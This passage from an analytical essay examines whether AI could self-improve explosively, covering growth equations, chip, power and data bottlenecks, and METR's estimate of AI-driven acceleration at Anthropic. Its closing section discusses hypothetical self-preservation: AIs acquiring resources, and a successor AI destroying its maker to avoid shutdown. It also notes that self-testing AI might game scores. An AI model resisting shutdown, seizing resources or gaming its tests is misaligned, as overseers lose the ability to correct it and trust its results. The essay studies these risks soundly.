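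The third phase depends on each round improving the system by the same proportion. Ord finds this plausible, but MetaRSI-v1's shrinking gains give reason to doubt it. If each round instead added a fixed amount, growth after the floor would be linear. If the gains shrank quickly enough, there would be no third phase.

Ability could level off at very different heights. The highest limit Ord lists is that of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments, and could not predict every chaotic system or win every unbalanced game. Below that is the most intelligence one can get from a given amount of resources, and our solar system has only one star to supply them. Silicon chips may reach their limit far below the best possible computer, and neural networks far below the best possible algorithm. Training data may contain too little about some skills, especially ones that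 people can't put into words. Self-improvement might also stall well before any of these limits because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

So two intelligence explosions could end at different levels, and the resulting systems would not necessarily be perfectly rational or close to all-knowing.

### How a measure can create or hide a singularity

This analysis treats *A* as a number, but there is no agreed way to measure intelligence. Switching from a scale to its logarithm, such as from the odds of winning at chess to chess ratings, can change whether progress is exponential but never whether there is a singularity, because when a quantity grows past every limit, so does its logarithm.

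The choice of scale does matter when only one of the scales has a maximum. If an AI agent makes ten mistakes per 100 hours of work and a developer removes one of them every month, the average time between mistakes is 10 hours at the start, 20 hours after five months, 100 hours after nine months and infinite after ten. On that measure there has been a singularity, even though the number of mistakes fell steadily from ten to zero and the share of tasks the agent got right rose only to its maximum of 100 percent.

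Physicists call a singularity of this kind a coordinate singularity, because a different choice of scale removes it. Ord suspects METR's time horizon could have one. An AI with an infinite horizon would never fail at the kinds of tasks in METR's test, however long they were. But it could still be bad at learning from few examples or at original work, and another AI could do the same tasks with far less computing power.

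Effective compute has a similar weakness, because even an unlimited amount might not produce a system that excels at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. This matters for Forethought's model, in which *A* is the efficiency of software. A singularity in efficiency would mean unlimited AI labor of a given quality, which is one reason Ord calls such a singularity a "labour explosion".

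### Whether more copies can shorten a round

AI could speed up the thinking in each round by running more copies or faster ones. GovAI emphasizes more copies, because only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today and automation could add the equivalent of millions. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) argues that extra copies would not speed up the most important part of the work, because each conceptual breakthrough builds on an understanding of the previous one. Faster thinking would help with that part, since an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could get through a year of successive insights in under four days.

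Liang relies on Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence and *N* workers divide the rest, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}$$

If *s* is a tenth, adding workers can make the work at most ten times as fast. Having the workers also think 100 times as fast raises the limit to 1,000 if the sequential tenth is all thinking, but only to about 20 if half of it is waiting for experiments that run no faster than before.

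Forecasts therefore depend heavily on whether a software explosion would supply more copies or faster ones. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold increase in effective compute might yield 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking only 4 times as fast. The copies would also be significantly more capable. But if Liang is right, the extra copies would contribute little to finding new insights.

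Liang's model describes a project as a list of roughly independent decisions, which many researchers can make at the same time, so it doesn't establish that insights are sequential. In the same paper's model of teams, adding people shortens a project until the extra coordination outweighs the benefit. Liang's model is also about how much human effort AI-assisted work requires. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) agrees that human judgment has to proceed one step at a time, but treats this as a reason to expect AI scientists to remove the bottleneck.

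A more basic gap in the argument is that many researchers can look for the next insight at once, even if insights have to come in order. Suppose each researcher has a 1 percent chance per week of finding it. One researcher takes 100 weeks on average, while 100 researchers searching independently take less than two. More copies therefore shorten the time to each insight, until testing an idea takes longer than finding it.

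This reply is weakest in assuming independence, because copies of one model share the same biases, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI researchers more varied than human ones, but today they are much less varied.

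The experiments by Sakarvadia and colleagues also compared working in sequence with working in parallel, giving both methods the same number of tokens, the units of text a model processes. In the parallel version, the model made many separate attempts to improve one starting solution without seeing the results of the others. On every task, several of the 12 sequential programs did better than this, which suggests that building on earlier results can help. But the parallel attempts beat most of the sequential programs at packing circles, and their solutions were more varied. The best approach combined the two, starting with parallel attempts and then refining the most promising ones in sequence. Adding a parallel start to three leading programs improved their results by 2 to 21 percent. However, these were small problems with automatic scores, much simpler than inventing a new architecture.

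Trammell's own argument is more moderate than Liang's and easier to defend. At any given time there is a limit to how many researchers a project can use, because some experiments have to wait for others and people or AIs have to divide up the work and combine the results. Better tools raise the limit. An accurate simulator of a factory, for example, lets engineers test many changes at once, and software for coordinating teams of agents does something similar for AI research. In Trammell's model, what happens after full automation depends on how fast this limit rises:

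- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual models hold.
- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it only rises fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but cannot make it accelerate indefinitely.

Nobody knows which case applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The limit would be the group size at which extra agents only duplicate each other's work, and researchers could then measure how much that limit changes with better coordination tools.

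For now there are only guesses. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines a company with 200,000 copies of the best human researcher, each 50 times as fast as a person, and guesses that AI progress would be about 20 times as fast. If research consisted only of thinking, the faster thinking alone would make progress 50 times as fast, so the guess implies that much of each round is spent waiting for something else.

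### Reporting generation times

Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later reinforcement learning stage, in which models train on problems with checkable answers. The rate of progress alone does not reliably predict future progress. If monthly growth started at 10 percent and rose by ten percentage points each month, ability would increase about 310-fold in a year. A smooth equation fitted to the first few months might predict a singularity, even though this pattern never reaches one.

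Acceleration is also hard to detect in time. Li and colleagues considered an observer who sees every improvement as it arrives and knows both the starting pace and exactly how much the pace would pick up in an explosion, which is far more than real observers know. If each improvement raises the software's quality by 10 percent, this observer needs 30 of them to tell acceleration from steady growth with a 5 percent chance of error. That takes 11 months on average, in a process that reaches its singularity after 17 months. If each improvement doubles the software's quality, the observer can tell after about 17 months, and the singularity comes after 19.

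A reported generation time is easy to misread without the gain from each round. If a company went from releasing one model a year with a 44 percent improvement to releasing two with 20 percent each, its generation time would halve but its yearly progress would stay the same. Companies also work on several models at once, so it is not obvious when a round begins. Reports would be more useful if they included the gain and showed how much of each round went to training runs, to other experiments and to waiting for people. A company whose rounds consist mostly of human review could shorten them a great deal by automating the review, while one that spends most of each round on a single long training run is already closer to the minimum length.

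## Chips, electricity and data: the expansion of 2026

A company can automate its own reviews, but it depends on suppliers for chips and electricity, and those suppliers have long waits. In the expansion of 2026, money has done little to shorten some of those waits. Five technology companies now spend more on capital projects, mostly data centers, than the world invests in producing oil and natural gas, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). Yet the agency's central forecast for data centers' electricity use in 2030 is close to the one it made in 2025, because equipment shortages limit how fast anyone can build.

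Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That is growth of about 16 percent a year. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers is growing faster, and rose 50 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the agency expects this use to triple by 2030, which works out at about 25 percent a year.

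Computing power grows faster than electricity use because newer chips do more with each unit of electricity. If that efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, the computing power of AI data centers roughly doubled in 2025 and will grow about 1.7-fold a year until 2030. If efficiency doubles every year, the figures are threefold and 2.5-fold. Growth slows in both cases, but a single company can outpace the total for a while by taking a larger share of it. For instance, Ho and Whitfill's figure for OpenAI's spending on computing amounts to 3.7-fold growth a year.

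### What money can speed up

The IEA lists six bottlenecks on a timeline that runs to six years: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory, and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit.

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make in the same factories as memory for phones and laptops. The market research firm IDC (2025) called this a zero-sum game, because a wafer used for one product can't be used for the other. It expected the supply of DRAM (working memory) to grow 16 percent in 2026 and that of NAND flash (storage) to grow 17 percent.

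TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that large cloud companies' capital spending will rise 98 percent in 2026 and another 50 percent in 2027, while memory's share of it rises from 47 percent in 2026 to 68 percent in 2027. If so, spending on memory will more than double in 2027, and spending on everything else will fall by about 9 percent. Much of the extra money will therefore pay for higher prices, which raises resource recalcitrance, measured in dollars per unit of computing power.

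Spending does shift existing memory from phones to AI. IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders now account for about half of available capacity (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). It expects phone makers to ship about 314 million fewer phones in 2027 than in 2025. But this source of growth is limited, because if AI already has half of the world's memory, taking the other half would only double its supply. Much of the supply is also unavailable to late buyers, because contracts lasting three to five years cover up to 70 percent of capacity at the largest manufacturers (Han, 2026, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*).

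IDC expects no relief before the second half of 2028. Part of the delay is a business decision. In June, IDC (2026) described "deliberate supply discipline" among the big producers, who prefer profitable products to higher volume. Buyers who guarantee years of purchases might persuade them to produce more. Better AI could help manufacturers get more working chips out of each wafer, or help developers use less memory, but it would do little to speed up factory construction. AI can also quickly improve the design of processors and packaging, but a new production line for them still takes years.

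A company can also speed up its research by renting existing computers, though this doesn't add to the world's supply of chips. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, which turned the previous quarter's operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

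Most of Anthropic's commitments extend much further ahead. A November amendment to its securities filing raised its purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion. Only $70.7 billion of that falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and about half comes after 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in, so it plans for growth near the bottom tenth of its forecasts. This caution is sensible because the company may have to pay for computers it doesn't use, but it also means that if AI suddenly became much better at research, the chips for a larger research effort would not be on order.

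Projects totaling more than 2,500 gigawatts, including solar farms, batteries and data centers, are stuck in queues for grid connections, the IEA found in *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency calculates that up to 1,600 gigawatts of them could connect in the near term if grid operators used better equipment and regulators allowed more flexible connections. A data center with a flexible connection might agree to use less power when the grid is strained, which is easier for a training run than for a hospital. AI could speed up the engineering studies and manage the power use, but regulators would still have to change the rules. There is less room for such shortcuts with new transmission lines and gas turbines, which have to be physically built.

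### How scarcity affects the pace

In Forethought's software equation, the size of a fixed stock of chips affects the speed of progress but not whether it accelerates. With *λ* at 0.6, halving the stock would slow progress by 34 percent.

Growth in the stock can keep software progress going when it would otherwise fade. With *β* at 0.75, and *r* therefore at 0.8, software efficiency settles at a steady growth rate if the stock grows at a steady rate *g*_*C*:

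$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta-\lambda}\,g_C = 4g_C$$

A chip supply that doubles every year would then support four doublings of software efficiency a year, but one that doubles every two years would support only two. Slower growth in the chip supply would slow software progress even though the laboratories had more chips than ever.

A shortage also makes it more valuable to find software that needs less of the scarce input. By TrendForce's figures, a way to do the same work with half the memory would save cloud companies about 24 percent of their capital spending in 2026 and 34 percent in 2027. More researchers will presumably look for one. But the shortage doesn't make it easier to find, and it leaves them with less computing power for experiments, so the shortage could either speed up or slow down software progress.

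### Loops through hardware

AI can also help reduce the shortage. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Hadshar, MacAskill and Davidson (2025) distinguish a feedback loop in software from one in chip technology, where AI designs better chips, and one in chip production, where AI helps make more of them.

A software improvement can reach every installed chip within days, while a better chip design affects only the chips that factories make after adopting it. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and adds 50 a year. The table compares three improvements that each double something, assuming that a new design takes one year to reach production and that new factories take two.

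| Improvement | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 200 | 250 |
| Software twice as efficient | 300 | 400 | 500 |
| New chips twice as fast | 150 | 250 | 350 |
| Twice as many factories | 150 | 200 | 300 |

The assumed delays are optimistic for factories, given how long the memory shortage is likely to last. Because construction takes so long, each round of these loops has a longer minimum duration than a round of software improvement. An intelligence explosion that took place within a year would be over before most of the hardware it prompted had arrived.

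The slow loops may matter more over a longer period. A software loop with an *r* of 0.8 fades on a fixed stock of chips, but it could keep accelerating if AI kept raising the stock's growth rate. This process would also be easier for people outside the laboratory to notice, because it would involve factories and power plants.

### Training data

A laboratory can train a thousand experimental models on the same text at once, whereas it has to divide its chips among them. AI can also produce more text, but it is difficult to get data from which models can learn something new.

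Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) divides the data problem into quantity, quality and coverage (whether the data includes a skill at all). It concedes that data could delay the automation of AI research. Models have plenty of code to learn from but few examples of good research judgment, and the skills they learn through reinforcement learning still don't transfer well to other tasks. Developers may have to record researchers' screens or build practice environments for most parts of the job.

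Once AI does the research, Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of data to be a problem, because better software needs less data, as well as less computing power, to reach the same ability, and experiments can reuse existing data.

Data quality is harder to improve. Developers have filtered out bad text and paid experts to demonstrate their skills, but both methods draw on what people already know. To go beyond the best human examples, AI has to make better ones itself, for instance by thinking for a long time about each answer. Forethought accepts that this would slow progress, but argues that it would do so by about the same proportion at every stage. Successive steps that would have taken 12, 10 and 8.3 months would take 18, 15 and 12.5 months if each took 50 percent longer, so progress would still accelerate.

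Nobody has measured whether the data penalty stays constant. An increase of only 4 percent per doubling would cancel the slight acceleration in Davidson and Houlden's median case. The penalty might well grow, because the further AI gets beyond human experts, the less they can help check its examples. But Forethought points out that data in many areas is already close to the best human quality, and if progress there hasn't slowed, the penalty is probably small.

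Coverage in the training data becomes a problem when AI invents new techniques. Models learned about the transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs, not from the paper that introduced it. A technique that an AI invented last week has no such literature, so the next model may understand it less well than the technique it replaced. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". AI can write the missing tutorials, though this takes computing power, and the problem would disappear once models could learn from a few examples, as people do.

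Forethought describes the slowdown from all this as fairly minor, and would be surprised if it made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. But a twofold slowdown would matter for Davidson and Houlden's forecast. At half their median speed-up, a year would bring two years' worth of progress, less than the three they thought more likely than not.

### Skills without a test

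The strongest objection is that for many skills the data doesn't exist. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that models get good at what they can practice, and that most text about a task describes it without recording how anyone did it. Programming is the exception, because the code is the work. No similar collection of examples exists for negotiating with a militia or raising money for a company. Even an algorithm that learns ten times as much from each example can't learn from data that doesn't exist.

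Simulation helps when a computer can score the result. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in four hours of practice, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Reed doubts that AI in an isolated data center could score itself on most other skills. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known benchmark. An AI that improved against its own tests could therefore get better scores without getting better at the work. Some information, such as what customers will buy, also doesn't exist until people choose.

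Forethought replies that even if a trained model transfers badly to a new task, the method used to train it may transfer well. The method behind AlphaZero worked for Go as well as chess, and the transformer, which researchers developed for text, also works for images and sound. AI could use programming and mathematics to develop a method for learning from few examples, test it on unfamiliar software, and then use it to learn ordinary jobs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Forethought guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion, although companies may refuse to hand over their data.

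The AlphaZero example doesn't answer Reed's objection, because chess and Go have exact rules and a clear winner. The transformer is a better example, and so are people, who learn many things that nobody scores. But 300 years of recordings made over four months can't include both a decision and a result that appeared five years later. An AI could learn from such recordings how managers write plans, but very little about which plans worked.

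Reed's argument is mainly about whether automated AI research would quickly produce superintelligence in every field. It is a weaker objection to a loop confined to AI research, where the laboratory can observe the work directly and test an idea by training a model. These tests are slow and expensive, though. If testing a research direction takes a two-week training run, a cluster that does nothing else produces 26 results a year. More clusters would produce more results, so the shortage of data for research judgment is partly due to a shortage of chips.

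## How much AI has sped up one laboratory: METR's assessment of Anthropic

Scarce chips, missing data and harder ideas all affect a laboratory at once, and the resulting pace of progress is the easiest thing to measure. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR had a small team at Anthropic to find out whether that pace had changed and how much of the change came from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

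### What METR measured

METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Some of the scores came from unreleased models, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR runs on donations and takes no payment for such work, though it accepts free model usage from AI companies.

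METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR could not observe Anthropic working without AI, so it compared the company's recent progress with its earlier progress. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier period also included some AI help, since Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

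In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend on METR's graph at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 for the earlier trend. If these points are equivalent to Epoch's, then at Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 4.5 points per doubling of computation, 15 points is a tenfold gain in effective compute, which is how Davidson and Houlden described a normal year, and 29 points is a gain of almost 90-fold.

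The interval around the 1.9 estimate understates its uncertainty. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analyzed the data in other reasonable ways, and 1.4 when it included models from every developer. METR suggests that the 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges the factor to be about two on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

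METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, which implies that AI multiplied the pace by about 1.7. If the causes add up, the pace would have risen from 1 to 1.2 without AI, instead of to 2, so AI's factor is 2/1.2, or 1.67. If the causes multiply, AI's factor is 2^0.8, or 1.74.

| Pace compared with the earlier rate | AI's factor if causes add | AI's factor if causes multiply |
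|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 2.41 |

The table holds the 80 percent fixed, although METR calls that figure substantially uncertain too. It is also the hardest figure for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, along with key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to trust its judgment here. METR also discloses that a team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR could lose future access if it criticizes redactions.

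Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up from AI had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a confidential version of that report, which gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

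The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2, which the company reaches when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

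### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

*When AI builds itself* gives much higher figures. Claude accounted for 80 percent of merged code, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent reported producing four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold.

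The share of code mainly shows who typed it. People probably didn't write all of the other 20 percent by hand, because each engineer would then have been merging up to 1.6 times as much handwritten code as in 2024 while also supervising Claude. Anthropic explains that the remainder includes automatically generated code, and that its tracking misses some of Claude's work.

Coding is also only part of research. If it used to take 40 percent of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the whole job takes 65 percent as long as before, and output rises about 1.5-fold. If coding used to take 80 percent of the time, output rises about 3.3-fold. The rest of the job may get slower, because people have to review all the new code, and Anthropic has found that review is now a bottleneck.

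Some of the extra code is work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to the problem for that long, so the fixes were probably worth less than four years of a person's work. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked about the value of people's work separately from its speed. Extra low-priority tasks can inflate the measured speed-up without adding much value.

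Staff estimates also have problems. In another May publication, METR (2026) criticized the small sample, coarse questions and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report.

The gain may still be large. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to the eightfold figure. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all of the models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with the modeling.

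Anthropic's tests suggest that the gain from AI has limits. Claude's best speed-up of a small training program rose from threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading this as a speed-up of real training. The company also gave Claude moments from real research sessions and asked it for the next step. Another Claude model rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time when the researcher had taken a detour, but only about 20 percent of the time when the researcher had chosen well.

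Cotra works in the other direction, using the pace of progress to estimate how much research labor has increased. If software used to supply half of all progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to contribute three times as much as before for the total to double. Allowing for other assumptions and for causes besides AI, Cotra uses a range of two to three. If experiments matter as much as labor, and growth in computing power for experiments has not sped up, labor has to rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Ideas have also become harder to find during the faster year, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

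So a tenfold gain in research labor is compatible with a twofold gain in progress. The square in this calculation comes from assuming that the supply of experiments grew no faster than before, and that assumption is doubtful.

### Chips for experiments

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But most of a laboratory's experiments are not training runs for released models. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that once AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more chips. With a formula from Ryan Greenblatt,

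$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}$$

if AI doubles labor and the company doubles research computing to match, software progress doubles. Labor accounts for 55 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Applied to METR's 80 percent, this leaves AI labor with 44 percent of the acceleration, or a speed-up of about 1.4 instead of 1.7.

Whether this contradicts METR depends on whether AI gets credit for what the extra chips contributed. Without AI, Anthropic would have had less reason to buy them, so in that sense AI caused their contribution too. But a software-only loop adds no chips, so only the 44 percent counts there.

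The size of the effect is uncertain because Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from what a sensible company would do. Chips were scarce in 2026, and a company that could not get enough would have relied more on labor. Anthropic has not published the figures needed to settle this. Midway through METR's visit, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

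This weakens one of the more promising arguments for a software-only explosion. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson reasoned that if labor had sped up, computing power had not, and progress had still doubled, then the strictest views about compute bottlenecks must be wrong. If research computing grew along with labor, the doubling is much weaker evidence about what happens when chips run short. Davidson was cautious about the inference anyway, and thought bottlenecks could still appear later.

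### A new training method that arrived late

Another explanation for the speedup requires almost no contribution from AIs doing research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts by a pseudonymous writer, compares Anthropic with OpenAI in response to METR's report. OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Anthropic's scores also began rising about twice as fast, but not until late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the industry's frontier did not speed up a second time to four times its old pace, so perhaps Anthropic was only late in applying the same method at scale.

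Epoch AI's data support the first half of this account. It found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. In a separate analysis, it found that reasoning models brought a one-time jump and two to three times faster progress on three measures of capability, but no acceleration on a fourth. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain the speed-up. OpenAI's experience therefore shows that a laboratory's pace can double, and stay doubled for a while, without AI doing the research.

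This explanation also fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together. If other companies had already sped up, comparing Anthropic only with its own past would overstate the recent change in the field.

Nostalgebraist's argument is less convincing about timing. Anthropic's first reasoning model came out in February 2025, well before the company's scores turned upward, so nostalgebraist has to assume that Anthropic took most of a year to scale the method up. METR also accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. METR's 80 percent figure is about why progress was still fast a year later, and the evidence for that is redacted.

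A larger model could also explain part of the rise. Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos, which is larger than the earlier Opus models, and no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the internal models rule this out, and that including recent ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. But a jump combined with a smaller change in pace fits quite well. In dprkay's version of the graph, the slope after the jump is 1.63 times the slope before it.

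Forecasters had expected less than any of these figures. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### A faster pace and an accelerating one

If AI did double the pace of software progress, the pace could then stay at the new level, fall back, or keep rising. An intelligence explosion requires it to keep rising.

Jones's equation shows how quickly a one-time gain would wear off. With *λ* at 0.6, AI has to multiply research effort about 3.2-fold to double the pace of software progress. The table compares that pace with the pace before AI helped, under three assumptions about how AI's multiplier changes next. All three cases assume that other research inputs triple every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate they have.

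| Time after the pace doubles | Multiplier stays at 3.2 | Multiplier triples every year | Multiplier grows tenfold every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 12 months | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 24 months | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

If AI stops getting more useful, most of the speed-up disappears within a year, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. As Cotra points out, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace. Even if AI's multiplier grows tenfold every year, the pace levels off at about three times the old one. The pace keeps rising only if the multiplier's growth rate also rises, which requires each software gain to add more research effort than the next gain needs.

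Cunningham and colleagues put that threshold at 15 percent more research effort per point on Epoch's index, with *r* at 1. Anthropic gained about 29 points in the year. A generous assumption is that AI gave no help at the start and multiplied labor tenfold by the end. If experiments count as much as labor, effort then rose 3.2-fold, or about 4 percent per point. If the whole tenfold gain counts as effort, the figure is still only 8 percent. These estimates are far from proof that the loop was too weak, because the two figures would be 12 and 26 percent if all the gain came with the last ten points, and an *r* above 1 would lower the threshold. But they show that a laboratory can double its pace even if the loop inside it would fade with a fixed stock of chips.

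Davidson reached a similar view by examining the three stages of the loop. A moderate rise in capability had added far more research labor than Davidson expected, so the link from better AI to more labor looked much stronger. The link from labor to total research effort looked only somewhat stronger, because research also depends on computing power. The link from effort back to better AI looked a little stronger. Davidson now expects AI to take over AI research sooner, but thinks progress could then either keep accelerating or not. Even without further acceleration, full automation would make progress two or three times as fast.

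METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although some researchers described "signs of life". The speedup from AI could jump again if AI learns to do that work; otherwise, people will keep doing it, and it will limit how fast the rest can go.

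If the pace rises again, to clearly more than 29 points a year over Anthropic's next two or three generations of models, while its computing power for training and experiments grows no faster than before, the feedback is getting stronger. If the pace holds steady or slows while AI takes over more of the research, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas is offsetting the extra effort. A steady pace alone would not be enough to tell, since a new training method could also produce one.

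Outsiders would need to see scores, AI's share of the research and the use of computing power together. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing measures of the last two and gives a first snapshot of the company's own. The scores may be the harder part. After a year of data, METR's interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so even a rise from 1.9 to 2.5 would be hard to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's models also have fewer and fewer questions left to get wrong on the benchmarks behind the index.

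## Why an AI might decline to improve itself: Salib's argument

METR's estimate is about AI systems that do the research Anthropic gives them. The growth models similarly count AI researchers as labor that their owner can use for anything. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks this labor might not be available for self-improvement, the task that matters most. In an argument he first posted in 2023 and expanded in 2024, he accepts that a capable AI may find it easy to improve itself. But he argues that most AIs able to do so would have good reason not to, because a more capable AI threatens the AI that builds it in the same way that it threatens people.

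Words like "fear" and "want" are shorthand here. The argument requires only that a system act as if it had goals, by making plans and choosing whatever advances them, whether or not it has a mind.

### The same premises with a different maker

The usual argument that advanced AI endangers people has three premises. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that a system can combine any level of ability with almost any goal. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so capable systems will tend to do both. The third is that alignment is hard. If all three are true, a highly capable AI will probably have goals that conflict with ours and the means to achieve them.

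None of these premises requires the maker to be human. An AI that builds a more capable AI has no guarantee that its successor will share its goals, and a successor with other goals may want the same resources. Bostrom expected nearly every AI to want more intelligence, but Salib points out that intelligence helps with a goal only if the improved system still has it.

A short online essay, *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, reaches the same conclusion and states the main exception, an AI that is misaligned with people but can solve alignment for itself. Without such an AI, according to the essay, a fast takeoff by a misaligned system is impossible. This claim is too strong, because an agent may accept a risk that it can't eliminate, as people do when they build AI.

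### Ways to build a better AI

Salib examines whether any of several methods of self-improvement would let an AI keep its goals. His example is Bostrom's imaginary AI whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible.

Suppose a paper clip AI builds a separate, more powerful AI to collect steel. The new AI starts taking apart the hardware its maker runs on, and destroys its maker when the maker tries to switch it off.

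The paper clip AI might do better to give the successor a copy of its own objective function, the formula that scores a system's behavior during training. An AI could copy this formula exactly, whereas people can't write down everything they value. However, if the formula credits each system only for the paper clips it makes itself, the successor would be a stronger competitor for the same metal.

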